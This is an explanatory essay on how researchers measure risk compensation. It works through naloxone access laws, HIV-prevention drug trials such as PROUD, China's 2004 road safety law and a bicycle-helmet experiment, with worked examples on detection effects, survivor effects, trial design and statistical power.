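One result in the cannabis studies is close to a negative control. Mathur and Ruhm found that cannabis shops were also associated with more deaths from non-opioid drugs such as stimulants, and they thought the shops had probably caused this increase. But if cannabis affects overdoses only by changing how people treat pain, stimulant deaths shouldn't change much, so the result could instead mean that states with shops differed in some other way. The test isn't clean, because many people take several drugs together.

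An unchanged negative control is evidence against a confounder only if that confounder would have changed it. For example, if B's cyclists were reckless because many were couriers in a hurry, car collisions would not reveal this. The count also has to be large enough to detect a difference.

Using a negative control to correct an estimate is riskier. Suppose car collisions are 60% more common in B than in A. Dividing the twofold increase in reckless cycling by 1.6 leaves a 25% increase, which the researcher might attribute to helmets. But this assumes that heavy traffic increases car collisions and reckless cycling by the same proportion. In the example it increases reckless cycling more, and the corrected figures would give an offset share of 0.7 even though helmets did not change how anyone rode.

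## How the choice of outcome changes the answer

The researcher comparing regions A and B could count reckless acts, but most studies count later events, such as crashes or deaths, because police and hospitals already record them. The later an event comes in the chain from risky act to death, the more factors other than behaviour can affect the count.

| Outcome | Example | What can change it when nobody behaves differently |
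|---|---|---|
| Risky acts | Doses of heroin taken | More of the people who take risks stay alive |
| Accidents | Overdoses | Dealers sell a stronger drug |
| Recorded incidents | Emergency visits for overdoses | Bystanders call for help more often |
| Injuries | Brain damage after an overdose | People who would have died survive with an injury |
| Deaths | Fatal overdoses | Ambulances arrive sooner |
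| Ratios | Deaths per recorded overdose | Hospitals hear about more of the mild cases |

A study of whether a safety measure works should count deaths, because they matter most and officials record nearly all of them. But deaths are a poor guide to how people behave, because a good safety measure can reduce them without changing behaviour. Surveys of risky acts measure behaviour more directly, but people may not admit to breaking the law. If a campaign makes them more willing to admit it, the survey results will look like a rise in risk-taking.

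### Detection and survivor effects

Suppose a town has 100 opioid overdoses a year. Bystanders call an ambulance for 60 of them and don't call for the rest because they fear the police. After a new law protects callers from prosecution, they call for 75. Emergency visits rise by 25%, although people overdose as often as before. This is a **detection effect**, a rise in recorded harm that comes from better recording.

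Suppose instead that the town hands out naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and deaths fall from 10 to 5 while overdoses stay at 100. The 5 people naloxone saved may overdose again. If each does so once a year, the town will have 105 overdoses in the second year and nearly 110 in the third, because naloxone saves about 5 more people each year. This is a **survivor effect**, a rise in later risky acts because people the measure saved are alive to commit them.

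A researcher who blamed the second year's extra overdoses on riskier behaviour would set m at 1.05 and e at 50%, and calculate an offset share of 5%. The true share is zero. The extra overdoses happened because the drug had saved 5 people, so they should not count against it.

The survivor effect is at most the number of people saved so far multiplied by how often each of them repeats the risky act. If a measure saves few people compared with the number who take the risk, this effect can't account for a large rise in risk-taking.

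### Naloxone laws and emergency visits

By mid-2017 every American state had made naloxone easier to get, mostly by letting people get it without a prescription of their own. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) used the different dates of these laws to compare urban areas before and after adoption, with data up to 2015. They adjusted for other opioid laws and for a separate straight-line trend in each state.

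| Outcome | Change after the law | Why it fits risk compensation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid-related emergency visits | +15% | More people overdose | Bystanders call for help more often, or people who would have died reach hospital |
| Arrests for possessing opioids | +17% | People use more | Police pay more attention to opioids, or more users survive |
| Opioid-related theft | +30% (significant only at the 10% level) | Users steal to pay for more drugs | Police note the drug more often, or more users survive |
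| Online searches for drug rehabilitation | −1.4% (significant only at the 10% level) | Users feel less need to stop | Chance |
| Opioid deaths | +1% (not significant) | Extra overdoses cancel the lives saved | The laws put little naloxone in people's hands |

These percentages come from the working paper. The published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022), reports the same pattern of more emergency visits, more theft and no measurable net fall in deaths. Its conclusion is gentler and describes naloxone as having a clear and important role in reducing harm.

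Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledged that they could not separate risk compensation from survival, so their estimates combine the two. Survival probably contributed little. Urban counties had about 0.6 opioid deaths per 100,000 people a month, or 90 a quarter in a state with 5 million urban residents. The 95% interval for the change in deaths runs from about −8% to +10%. If nobody took more risk and deaths fell by the full 8%, naloxone would save about 7 people a quarter, and fewer than 30 extra people would be alive after a year. Emergency visits rose by an estimated 266 per state per quarter, so each survivor would have to visit about nine times a quarter to account for the increase.

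A greater willingness to seek help is harder to rule out. Doleac and Mukherjee reasonably argued that if bystanders were calling for help more often, deaths should have fallen too, but the fall could be too small to detect. In the imaginary town, a 15% rise in emergency visits means 69 of the 100 overdoses reach hospital instead of 60. If the 9 extra people are milder cases with a 5% risk of death, preventing every death among them would avert about 0.45 of the town's 10 deaths. That 4.5% fall is well inside the interval.

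The bias can also go the other way. Doleac and Mukherjee cite a Baltimore survey in which fewer people said they would call an ambulance after naloxone training than before it. If bystanders treat more overdoses at home, emergency visits can stay level while overdoses rise.

The estimate for emergency visits is also weak because it uses counts instead of rates. In 2010, the states that adopted early averaged 2,420 opioid-related visits a quarter, and those that adopted late averaged 898. If visits had then grown by 30% everywhere for unrelated reasons, the early adopters would have gained 726 and the late adopters 269. That difference of 457 is larger than the estimated effect. Controlling for state trends removes this difference if visits grew steadily, but not if growth sped up during the epidemic. The result also depends on individual states. In the Midwest, the estimate is a statistically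 insignificant 294 extra visits, and it drops to 25 without Ohio.

Doleac and Mukherjee tested for detection effects in the crime data. If police had only become more likely to record that a theft involved opioids, total theft should not have changed. They estimated that total theft rose by 4.8 per million residents a month, far more than the 0.4 rise in opioid-related theft, and took this as evidence against relabelling. But the 95% interval for total theft runs from a fall of 20 to a rise of 30, so the test is too imprecise to show whether the 0.4 thefts per million were new or relabelled.

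However, *With a Little Help from My Friends*, which Rees and colleagues wrote at about the same time, associated the laws with 9% to 11% fewer opioid deaths between 1999 and 2014. Doleac and Mukherjee attributed the disagreement to their use of monthly local data rather than annual state totals, their fuller set of controls, and their inclusion of 2015, when many more states had laws. The extra year helps only to a limited extent, because 21 of the 41 laws that they count as in force by the end of 2015 took effect that year, and the data cover only a few months of each of those 21.

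### Alexeev's replication and the earlier reply

In *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, published in *Economic Inquiry*, Alexeev (2026) raised three main objections. He could not verify the source of the Google search data, he thought the dates of the laws were wrong, and he judged the statistical inference invalid, which would make the reported significance levels unreliable. After correcting these problems, he used a triple difference, which subtracts the change in a second comparison group, and found that the laws did not increase emergency admissions for opioids. He concluded that the moral hazard of naloxone "lacks empirical support".

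Filter, which is sympathetic to harm reduction, reports in *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* that Alexeev could not reproduce the local search trends. He said Google does not supply such frequent and local data for a topic as specialised as naloxone. The hospital data lacked some quarters for 15 states, and the figures for 10 states did not match those in the original study. He also found almost no opioid-related thefts in the police data for 2015.

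Alexeev told Filter that his corrected estimate was "a very precise zero". The original estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 28 to 504 extra visits a quarter, or about 2% to 29%. How strongly the two results conflict therefore depends on the width of Alexeev's interval. If it excluded rises above 5%, it would rule out most of the original range but still allow a small rise in visits.

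The files in Alexeev's *ECIN Replication Package* (2025) have the advantage of covering 2005 to 2018, which includes three years after the original data ended, when many more states had laws in force. But he still measures emergency admissions. Finding no effect on admissions could mean that people overdosed no more often, or that they overdosed more often while bystanders with naloxone called fewer ambulances. His result removes the main evidence for risk compensation, but it doesn't show that drug users behaved as before.

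Doleac and Mukherjee do not seem to have published a reply to Alexeev, but they had already answered earlier critics on some of the same points. In *The moral hazard of life-saving innovations* (2018), an article for the institute that issued their working paper, they said that they had reviewed the legislation and found five states where an earlier date was defensible. Using those dates barely changed the results. Adding a control for Medicaid expansion if anything strengthened them.

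This is only a partial answer on the dates. Illinois was not among the five states, and Doleac and Mukherjee date its law to September 2015. Other economists consider Illinois the first state to let people get naloxone directly from pharmacists, in 2010. The two groups define the laws differently, so both dates may be correct. Dating a law too late usually makes a real effect look smaller, because the comparison period then includes years when the law was in force. It can also create a false effect if something else happens around the later date.

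Other critics had asked whether the laws increased access to naloxone. Doleac and Mukherjee replied that if they hadn't, the estimates would be biased towards zero, so finding effects suggested that they had. That reasoning works only if nothing else caused the effects, which is the point in dispute. Their nationwide evidence that the laws had changed access was a 7% rise in Google searches for naloxone, in data that Alexeev could not verify.

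### How much naloxone the laws supplied

Prescription records are a better check on whether people gained the protection. *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone* (Peet, Powell and Pacula, 2024) counted how much naloxone retail pharmacies dispensed before and after states allowed them to supply it without an individual prescription. It also separated the years before and after 2016, when Narcan, the first approved naloxone nasal spray, reached the market. Naloxone had previously come as an injection that required training. The figures are in *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* (2025), a summary by the American National Bureau of Economic Research.

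| Period | Extra naloxone dispensed per 100,000 people a quarter | Deaths from heroin and other non-synthetic opioids |
|---|---|---|
| Laws before Narcan | 1.4 | No change |
| Narcan arrives in states that already had laws | 9.2 | −10% |
| Laws adopted after Narcan | 12.7 | −39% |

The rise of 1.4 before Narcan was a 164% increase, but from a very low level. In a state with 5 million urban residents, that is 70 extra prescriptions a quarter. Doleac and Mukherjee's data end in 2015, before the Narcan nasal spray, and their estimate of 266 extra emergency visits would mean nearly four visits for each extra prescription. It seems unlikely that so little naloxone could have changed so many people's behaviour.

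Kits also came from sources other than pharmacies. Doleac and Mukherjee report that a harm-reduction group in North Carolina gave kits to more than 27,000 people at high risk in the three years after that state's law. In a state of about 10 million, that is more than 20 kits per 100,000 people a quarter, many times the extra pharmacy supply. Nobody knows how many of those kits the group would have handed out without the law, and few other states have such figures. The effect of the early laws on total supply is therefore uncertain, and so is their protective effect.

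If the early laws supplied little naloxone, that alone could explain the flat death rate that Doleac and Mukherjee attributed to riskier use. The later fall in deaths shows that any riskier use did not fully offset naloxone's benefit for non-synthetic opioids, but it doesn't rule out a partial offset.

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin, complicates both studies because it spread through the American drug supply during these years. According to NBER, one dose of naloxone is typically too little to reverse a fentanyl overdose, and neither the laws nor Narcan reduced deaths from synthetic opioids. Whether naloxone appears to work therefore depends on which deaths are counted. Heroin deaths would also fall wherever dealers replaced heroin with fentanyl, even without naloxone, so the 39% decline may overstate the benefit if fentanyl spread faster in the adopting states.

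In the Midwest, Doleac and Mukherjee found that opioid deaths rose by 14% after the laws, with fentanyl-related deaths accounting for about four-fifths of the rise. They suggested that naloxone might have led users to seek stronger drugs or take less care over what they bought. But someone who buys the usual amount from the usual dealer also runs a higher risk once the dealer has mixed in fentanyl. Deaths did not rise in the West, and Doleac and Mukherjee suggested this could be because the black tar heroin common there does not mix easily with fentanyl. That observation fits a change in supply just as well as a change in users' behaviour.

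They also checked deaths from suicide, heart disease and road accidents, and found no effect of the laws. These are sensible negative controls for economic despair, poor health and general recklessness. But the arrival of fentanyl, the most obvious rival explanation, wouldn't change any of them, so they can't rule it out.

### Infections among users of HIV-prevention drugs

People at risk of HIV can take drugs known as PrEP (pre-exposure prophylaxis), which protect well against HIV but not against chlamydia or gonorrhoea. Researchers can therefore use those two infections to look for riskier behaviour, just as seat-belt research uses harm to pedestrians, whom seat belts don't protect. If people on PrEP stop using condoms, they should catch chlamydia and gonorrhoea more often. But more frequent testing can also raise the number of recorded infections, even if people catch no more of them.

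People on PrEP usually visit a clinic every three months, where staff test them for sexually transmitted infections, while many other people are tested once a year or only when they notice symptoms. Suppose a group of 100 people catches 2 symptomless infections a month, or 24 a year, and each clears up by itself after six months.

| Testing schedule | Tests a year | True infections | Infections found | Positive tests |
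|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 100 | 24 | 12 | 12% |
| Every three months | 400 | 24 | 24 | 6% |

Suppose an annual test finds only the infections people caught in the previous six months, while tests every three months find them all. If people switch from annual to quarterly tests when they start PrEP, their recorded infections double even if their behavior doesn't change. The share of tests that are positive halves, so a researcher who chose that outcome might conclude that PrEP had made people more careful.

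The two errors don't cancel when behaviour really changes. If true infections rose by 25%, to 30 a year, the clinics would find 30 where they had found 12 before. A researcher who ignored the change in testing would put m at 2.5 instead of 1.25. Testing everyone in the study every three months, starting well before anyone receives the drug, would solve most of the problem. Even then, earlier treatment stops some people from passing an infection on, so real infections could fall without people becoming more careful.

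Counting sexual partners avoids the testing problem but brings back the survival problem. Doleac and Mukherjee cite Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman (2006), who found that treating people with HIV more than doubled their number of sexual partners. Some of them may have worried less about the disease. But treatment also kept people alive and well enough to have sex, which would have raised the number even if their attitude to risk had stayed the same.

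### China's road law and deaths per accident

In October 2003 China passed its first major road safety law, which took effect the following May. It required seat belts and liability insurance, banned driving after drinking, and introduced penalty points. *Deadlier Road Accidents?* (Ho and Aney, 2018) compares road accidents with fires in the same provinces from 2000 to 2007, assuming that the two would have followed parallel trends without the law.

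In Ho and Aney's simplest estimates, accidents fell by 47%, injuries by 18% and deaths by 9%, while deaths per accident rose by 57%. They showed that this pattern can occur when every driver becomes more careful, but a researcher who looked only at deaths per accident might conclude that seat belts and insurance had led people to drive faster.

Suppose cautious drivers have many minor accidents and reckless drivers have fewer but worse ones. After the law, cautious drivers have 60% fewer accidents and reckless drivers have 5% fewer.

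| | Accidents before | Deaths before | Accidents after | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious drivers | 800 | 20 | 320 | 8 |
| Reckless drivers | 200 | 80 | 190 | 76 |
| All drivers | 1,000 | 100 | 510 | 84 |

Deaths per 100 accidents rise from 10 to 16.5, even though both groups have fewer accidents and their accidents are no more severe. The ratio rises because most of the accidents that no longer happen were minor. The same problem limits the use of injuries per accident to measure how well a helmet protects, since that ratio also changes when the mix of people who crash changes.

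Another possible explanation is that fewer accidents were recorded. Under the new law, insurance premiums depended partly on a driver's number of accidents, which gave drivers a reason to settle minor damage privately. If accidents really fell only as much as deaths, about 42% of those that would previously have been recorded must have gone unrecorded. That seems high, but some minor accidents probably did go unrecorded, which would raise the ratio even if crashes were no deadlier.

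Deaths are harder to hide, though local officials in China could lose promotions if accidental deaths exceeded a limit. Ho and Aney compared police counts of road deaths, 104,372 in 2003 and 98,738 in 2005, with health ministry estimates of 220,000 and 206,000. The police count deaths within seven days of an accident and the ministry within thirty. The police figure was about 47% of the ministry's in 2003 and 48% in 2005, so police did not start recording a much smaller share of deaths after the law.

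Ho and Aney also considered whether drivers were deliberately killing people they had hit, since compensation for a disabled victim could cost a Chinese driver far more than compensation for a dead one. Newspapers had reported such cases. If this explained the higher ratio, injuries per accident should have fallen, but they rose by 45%. Deaths per accident also rose no faster in provinces with expensive health care, where the incentive to kill would have been greatest.

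The comparison with fires barely changes the simplest estimate for deaths, which is almost the same as a plain before-and-after comparison. Before the law, there were 0.86 road deaths per 10,000 people and only 0.02 fire deaths, so even if fire deaths had halved, the estimate would have changed by just 0.01. Controlling for traffic, income and other provincial differences increases the estimated fall in road deaths from 9% to about 20%. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but neither estimate supports the idea that the law made Chinese roads more dangerous.

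### Naming the main outcome in advance

A researcher who measures several outcomes can interpret almost any result as a sign that people took more risk. More emergency visits after a naloxone law suggest that people overdosed more, but fewer visits could suggest the same if bystanders now treat overdoses at home. Unless the researcher says beforehand which results would count as an offset, no result can be evidence against one.

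Testing more outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. The main national results in Doleac and Mukherjee's working paper cover twelve outcomes. If twelve outcomes were independent and there were no real effects, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level. Six of the paper's outcomes were significant, which is too many to attribute to chance. But the outcomes weren't independent, and one unmeasured cause, such as a surge in the drug supply, could have moved most of them together.

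A workable rule is to choose, before seeing the results, the earliest event in the chain that meets three conditions. More risk-taking would change it, the safety measure can't change it directly, and the way it is recorded stays the same before and after the measure. For a seat-belt law, that could be collisions between cars and pedestrians. For naloxone, emergency visits fail the last two conditions. How often and how much a fixed group of users take opioids would be a better outcome, provided researchers interview them in the same way throughout. Following a fixed group also removes most of the survivor effect, if researchers compare only the periods when each person was alive.

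A review for ambulance crews on EMS1 describes a study that associated naloxone and related laws with 14% fewer overdose deaths and found no increase in opioid use. Opioid use is a more direct measure of risk compensation than emergency visits or deaths, although users may under-report what they take.

The researcher should also name a second outcome that would reveal a change in recording. *Trends and characteristics during 17 years of naloxone distribution and administration* examined an overdose-prevention programme in Pittsburgh and listed five questions in a public registration. It added three more during the analysis, including whether a law protecting callers had changed the share of overdoses at which someone rang the emergency number. A researcher studying emergency visits needs that share, because dividing visits by it gives an estimate of overdoses. If visits rise by 15% while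 the share of overdoses with a call rises from 60% to 69%, the estimated number of overdoses hasn't changed.

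## Experiments that separate feeling protected from being protected

In an experiment, researchers assign a protection at random, so the groups differ only by chance at the start and the researchers don't have to work out why people adopted it. But people respond to the protection they think they have, so an experiment can detect risk compensation only if the groups hold different beliefs about their protection.

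### Why a placebo trial can't detect the response

Suppose researchers give one group a drug that prevents 40% of infections and another group an identical-looking placebo, and nobody knows who has which. Everyone thinks they have an even chance of being protected, and this makes everyone's behaviour 10% more dangerous. If each group would otherwise have had 100 infections, there will be 110 in the placebo group and 66 in the drug group. The drug group has 40% fewer infections, so the researchers measure the drug's protective effect correctly. But both groups took the same extra risk, so comparing their behaviour won't reveal it.

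Researchers testing PrEP, the HIV-prevention drugs, used placebos partly to stop differences in sexual behaviour from distorting their estimates of how well the drugs worked (Dunn and Glidden, 2015, *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*). The European Medicines Agency stated that such trials cannot be used to assess risk compensation.

Comparing participants' behaviour before and during a trial doesn't isolate the effect of feeling protected, because taking part can change behaviour in other ways. *Sexual behaviour, changes in sexual behaviour and associated factors among women*, a study of women in Tanzania, notes that researchers are ethically required to offer participants free condoms and counselling, and that many participants then take fewer risks. If counselling cuts risky behaviour by 30%, it will hide a 10% rise caused by feeling protected.

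In iPrEx, a placebo trial of PrEP, Marcus and colleagues asked people which pill they thought they had. They compared 553 people who believed they had the drug with 223 who believed they had the placebo. The first group had more partners from the start, but the gap didn't grow during the trial, and condom use didn't differ. Dunn and Glidden point out that another 1,429 people made no guess, which left the estimates imprecise. Nobody yet knew how well the drug worked, so people who believed they had it didn't necessarily believe they were safe. Marcus and colleagues thought that clinic visits, testing and counselling might have encouraged safer sex, as quoted in London's summary for the Guttmacher Institute.

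### Letting people know what they have

In *Study designs for identifying risk compensation behavior*, Underhill (2013) treats choosing a design as balancing rigour against research ethics. The main designs differ in what participants know.

| Design | What participants know | What the comparison measures | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded placebo trial | They may have either pill | Protective effect | Some people go without the drug, but they agreed to that |
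| Open-label, with the drug for everyone | They have the drug | Change over time, from any cause | Low |
| Immediate or delayed access | Whether they have the drug yet | Net effect on harm, and the difference in behaviour | One group waits for protection |
| Different information for each group | What the researchers tell them | Effect of belief | Researchers withhold information or lie |

After iPrEx and two other trials, Grant and colleagues offered participants open-label PrEP, meaning that people knew what they were taking. Those who accepted and those who declined both reported fewer partners and less sex without condoms over time, by similar amounts. But people chose their own group, so a difference in their circumstances could have hidden a behavioral response to the drug.

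Researchers can also follow the same people before and after telling them that their pills are real. *Sexual behaviour of heterosexual men and women receiving antiretroviral pre-exposure prophylaxis* (2013) describes such a study of people whose partners had HIV, and suggests that their behaviour did not change substantially. But something else may have changed around the same time and affected the result.

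Researchers can ethically compare people who believe a measure protects them with people who believe it doesn't by delaying access for a randomly chosen group. People who are waiting for a drug correctly believe that they don't have it, so researchers don't have to lie to anyone. Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) argue in *Give PrEP a chance* that a proper test would make this comparison, but they are too pessimistic in concluding that ethics rule it out.

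### Immediate and delayed access in the PROUD trial

The PROUD trial used this design at 13 sexual health clinics in England. McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, report that it enrolled 544 men who had recently had anal sex without a condom. The researchers gave 275 of them PrEP immediately and planned to give it to the other 269 a year later.

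Three men in the immediate group and 20 in the deferred group caught HIV during the comparison. The rates were 1.2 and 9.0 per 100 person-years, a relative reduction of 86% (90% confidence interval 64% to 96%). This reduction is r, the net effect after any change in behaviour.

The evidence on behaviour is weaker. McCormack and colleagues found no significant difference in the total number of partners after a year. But 21% of the immediate group reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners in the previous 90 days, compared with 12% of the deferred group. A test for a trend across the numbers of partners gave p = 0.03. Only 406 men returned the questionnaire that year, and a result this strong can easily arise by chance when researchers compare several outcomes. Dunn, who worked on the trial, and Glidden call the evidence marginal.

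The researchers also counted bacterial infections, which PrEP does not prevent. They diagnosed at least one in 57% of the immediate group and 50% of the deferred group. Men in the immediate group had more tests because they came in to collect their pills. Adjusting for this gave an odds ratio of 1.07 (90% interval 0.78 to 1.46), where 1 means no difference. If some men came for extra tests because they had taken extra risks, the adjustment will have removed part of the behavioural response.

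Subtracting PROUD's 86% reduction from the protective effect in the placebo trials does not give a valid offset, because the result mixes changes in pill-taking with changes in sexual behaviour. The reduction in PROUD was larger than in any placebo trial, so the offset would be negative. McCormack and colleagues suggest that this is because people have less incentive to take a pill every day if it may be a dummy. The placebo trials therefore underestimated how well the drug works for people who know they have it.

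PROUD's deferred group was also an imperfect guide to how men behave without protection. Doctors prescribed 174 emergency courses of HIV drugs to 85 of these men after possible exposures. The men also knew they would get PrEP later, and some may have put off risky sex until then, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

Once the benefit was clear, the delay became unacceptable, and in October 2014 the trial's steering committee decided to offer PrEP to everyone still waiting. Dunn and Glidden conclude that researchers can now hardly justify a group without PrEP, except perhaps where it is not yet policy. A delay is easier to defend when a health service can't reach everyone at once and researchers randomise only the order in which people receive the treatment.

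### Crossing belief with protection

PROUD changed both whether people had protection and whether they believed they had it. A two-by-two design varies the two separately. The table applies this design to the town with the new restraint, where the protective effect is 40% and feeling protected makes people's behaviour 25% more dangerous. Each cell shows the number of injuries in a group that would have 100 injuries without protection or reassurance.

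| Injuries | Told they are protected | Told they are not protected |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | 75 | 60 |
| Not protected | 125 | 100 |

Each of the four comparisons between neighbouring numbers has a different meaning:

- **75 against 60:** how much harm belief adds among protected people. These 15 injuries are the behavioural offset.
- **125 against 100:** how much harm a false sense of security causes among people with no protection.
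- **60 against 100:** the protective effect when people behave as they did before.
- **75 against 125:** the protective effect when people take more risk. Here it is again 40%, but it would be smaller if, say, the restraint worked less well in faster crashes.

The offset share is 15/40, or 37.5%. PROUD compared people who were protected and knew it with people who were unprotected and knew it. In the town, that would mean comparing 75 with 100, which gives the net fall of 25% but not the offset share. Separating feeling protected from being protected also requires a protection that people can't detect for themselves, which rules out better brakes.

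Psychologists call this the balanced placebo design. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) describes how researchers used it with healthy volunteers to separate the effects of alcohol, caffeine and nicotine from the effects of expecting them. Miller and colleagues knew of no trial that had used it with patients.

The ethical difficulty is that researchers lie to two of the four groups. In a blinded trial, they don't tell people whether they are getting the drug or a placebo, but they don't tell anyone that a placebo is the drug. Falsely telling people they are protected from HIV would be indefensible, because the experiment would work by encouraging them to risk a lifelong infection. The American Psychological Association bars deception in research that psychologists reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Falsely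 telling people they are not protected is less dangerous, but they would be taking a drug, with its side effects, without agreeing to it.

Miller and colleagues propose "authorized deception", in which researchers warn volunteers that they will deceive some participants and explain everything afterwards. This gives people a choice about being deceived, though it wouldn't make false reassurance about HIV safer. The warning may also make participants suspicious. If half of those told that they were protected didn't believe it, the measured effect of belief would shrink from 25% to 12.5% in the town.

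Researchers can calculate the offset share without the most dangerous group, because it depends only on the 100, the 60 and the 75. They can sometimes get the 60 by not mentioning the protection, instead of lying about it. *Decrease in sexual risk behaviours after early initiation of antiretroviral therapy* describes a randomised trial in Côte d'Ivoire that came close to this. Early treatment of people with HIV also protects their sexual partners, but at first the researchers gave participants no specific information about that benefit. Those who started treatment early took no more sexual risk than the others. The paper cautiously presents this as evidence against risk compensation. But people have no reason to respond to a protection they don't know about, so we would expect the same result even if knowing about it would have led them to take more risk.

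Researchers can also create a difference in belief by telling only some people a true fact. Circumcision lowers a man's risk of catching HIV from a woman, and some circumcised men don't know this. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of them and compare how the two halves behave. *Learning That Circumcision Is Protective against HIV*, a study in Cape Town, recommends randomising information in this way. The other half go without useful information until the study ends, so a longer study is harder to justify. The design also stops working once the fact is widely known.

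### A bicycle helmet and a balloon on a screen

Deceiving participants is easier to accept when the risk they face is imaginary. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told 80 people they were in an eye-tracking study. They randomly assigned 39 to wear the tracker on a bicycle helmet and 41 to wear it on a baseball cap. The tracker wasn't tracking anything, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

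Participants pressed a button to inflate a balloon on a screen. Each press earned pretend money, but the balloon could burst on any press from the first to the 128th, and they lost that round's money if it did. In rounds where the balloon didn't burst, people in helmets pressed an average of 40.4 times, compared with 31.1 for people in caps. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences, but the two groups didn't differ in anxiety.

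A helmet can't stop a balloon from bursting on a screen, and nobody had described it as safety equipment. The result doesn't fit ordinary risk compensation, and it challenges Hedlund's condition that people must notice a safety measure before they respond to it. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet made people think of safety without realizing it, and that this made them bolder in general. If so, a helmet might encourage cyclists to take risks it doesn't protect them from.

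The result is too uncertain to apply to cycling yet. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 16 presses. With about 40 people in each group, a difference had to be at least roughly 0.45 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and Gamble and Walker found 0.59. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, any significant result in that direction would have been at least double the true effect.

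Taking more risk in this game could also increase a player's average winnings, whereas on a road it could lead to a broken leg. The chance that a balloon survives k presses is 1 − k/128, so average winnings are proportional to k × (1 − k/128), which is highest at 64 presses. Someone who always stopped at 40 would win about 17% more on average than someone who always stopped at 31.

Studies of actual riding give mixed results. Gamble and Walker discuss an experiment by Fyhri and Phillips in which cyclists rode downhill with and without a helmet. Regular helmet users rode more cautiously without one, but people who didn't normally wear a helmet rode no faster with one. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* mentions one study in which helmets had no effect on speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with them. A review of meta-analyses, *Effectiveness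 of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, found no clear causal link between helmets and riskier cycling. These studies test how helmets affect cycling more directly than the balloon game does, but they didn't repeat Gamble and Walker's experiment, so they don't confirm or refute its result.

### Self-report, counselling and short follow-up

*Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* (Toh, Lépine and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dakar, Senegal, whose main question was risk compensation. Health workers referred one group of women for PrEP immediately and the other group after the final survey. Clients pay more for sex without a condom, so the women had a financial reason to respond to PrEP by using condoms less often.

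The proportion of women who said they had used a condom with all of their last three clients was 11 percentage points higher in the group that health workers referred first (95% interval 0.8 to 21.2). Contact with health workers may have encouraged condom use, or women on PrEP may have been more inclined to give the answer that health workers wanted.

To check the answers, Toh and colleagues also used a list experiment, which estimates condom use without any woman revealing her own answer. Each woman says how many statements on a list are true, but not which ones, and the researchers randomly choose whether her list includes a statement about condom use. If the average is 2.1 true statements without it and 2.8 with it, about 70% of the women used condoms. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, because the answers to the other statements add random variation.

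The Dakar results cover only three to eight months after referral, and PROUD's comparison lasted about a year. People may need longer to trust a drug or to give up an old habit. An early trial also measures the response to what people believed at the time. Toh and colleagues note that newer studies of PrEP find risk compensation more often, as we would expect if people have become more confident that it works.

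Counselling may also make the difference between the groups smaller than it would be outside the trial, if every participant gets more advice than ordinary patients do. PROUD offered only the clinics' usual advice, which makes its result easier to apply to ordinary care. But it enrolled only men who already had sex without condoms. Dunn and Glidden warn that some men who always use condoms might stop once they can get PrEP, and the trial could not detect that response.

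Interviews can reveal individual changes that don't show up in group averages. Rojas Castro and colleagues report that in one interview study, about half of 41 PROUD participants said they had taken more risks on PrEP. The interviews had no comparison group, and some men might have taken more risks anyway. But if other participants became more careful, the average number of partners could stay the same even though many individuals changed their behavior.

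### What a null result is worth

A study that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small. A common rule gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the proportion of people who normally take the risk and d is the change the researcher wants to detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 is for a test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding a change of size d (80% power).

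If 20% of people normally take the risk, detecting a rise of 5 percentage points requires 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² = 1,024 people in each group. Detecting a 2-point rise requires 6,400 per group. A study with 200 people in each group would miss a real 5-point rise more than three times out of four.

By this rule, PROUD could reliably detect only a rise of about 12 points in the proportion of men with a bacterial infection. It was a pilot for a planned trial of 5,000 men, which could have detected a rise of about 4 points. The interval for PROUD's odds ratio corresponds to infections in 44% to 60% of the immediate group, against 50% of the deferred group, so "no significant difference" is compatible with a considerable increase.

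A study needs many more participants if few people take up the protection. If only half the group uses it, the average response halves, and the study needs four times as many people. In Dakar, referral raised PrEP use by only 34.5 percentage points, which multiplies the required number by more than eight. Toh and colleagues had planned to detect a 13-point difference in condom use between the groups. To produce that difference with this uptake, PrEP would have had to change condom use by about 38 points among the women who took it because of the referral. They also had data from only 308 of the 500 women, and they acknowledge that the study had low power.

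### Testing whether an offset is too small to matter

In an **equivalence test**, the researcher assumes that the difference is large enough to matter and needs evidence to reject that assumption, whereas in an ordinary significance test the researcher looks for evidence against the assumption of no difference. A small, noisy study therefore can't establish equivalence just by failing to detect a difference.

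The researcher has to choose the threshold in advance, and it should depend on the protective effect. If s is the largest offset share that the researcher is willing to ignore, rearranging the earlier formula gives the largest acceptable value of m, the factor by which behaviour multiplies harm:

m = 1 + s × e / (1 − e)

Suppose a loss of up to a quarter of the protection is acceptable, 20% of people normally take the risk, and harm rises in proportion to the percentage who take it.

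| Protective effect | Largest acceptable multiplier | Largest acceptable rise from 20% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 0.6 points | about 83,000 |
| 40% | 1.17 | 3.3 points | about 2,300 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 20 points | about 64 |

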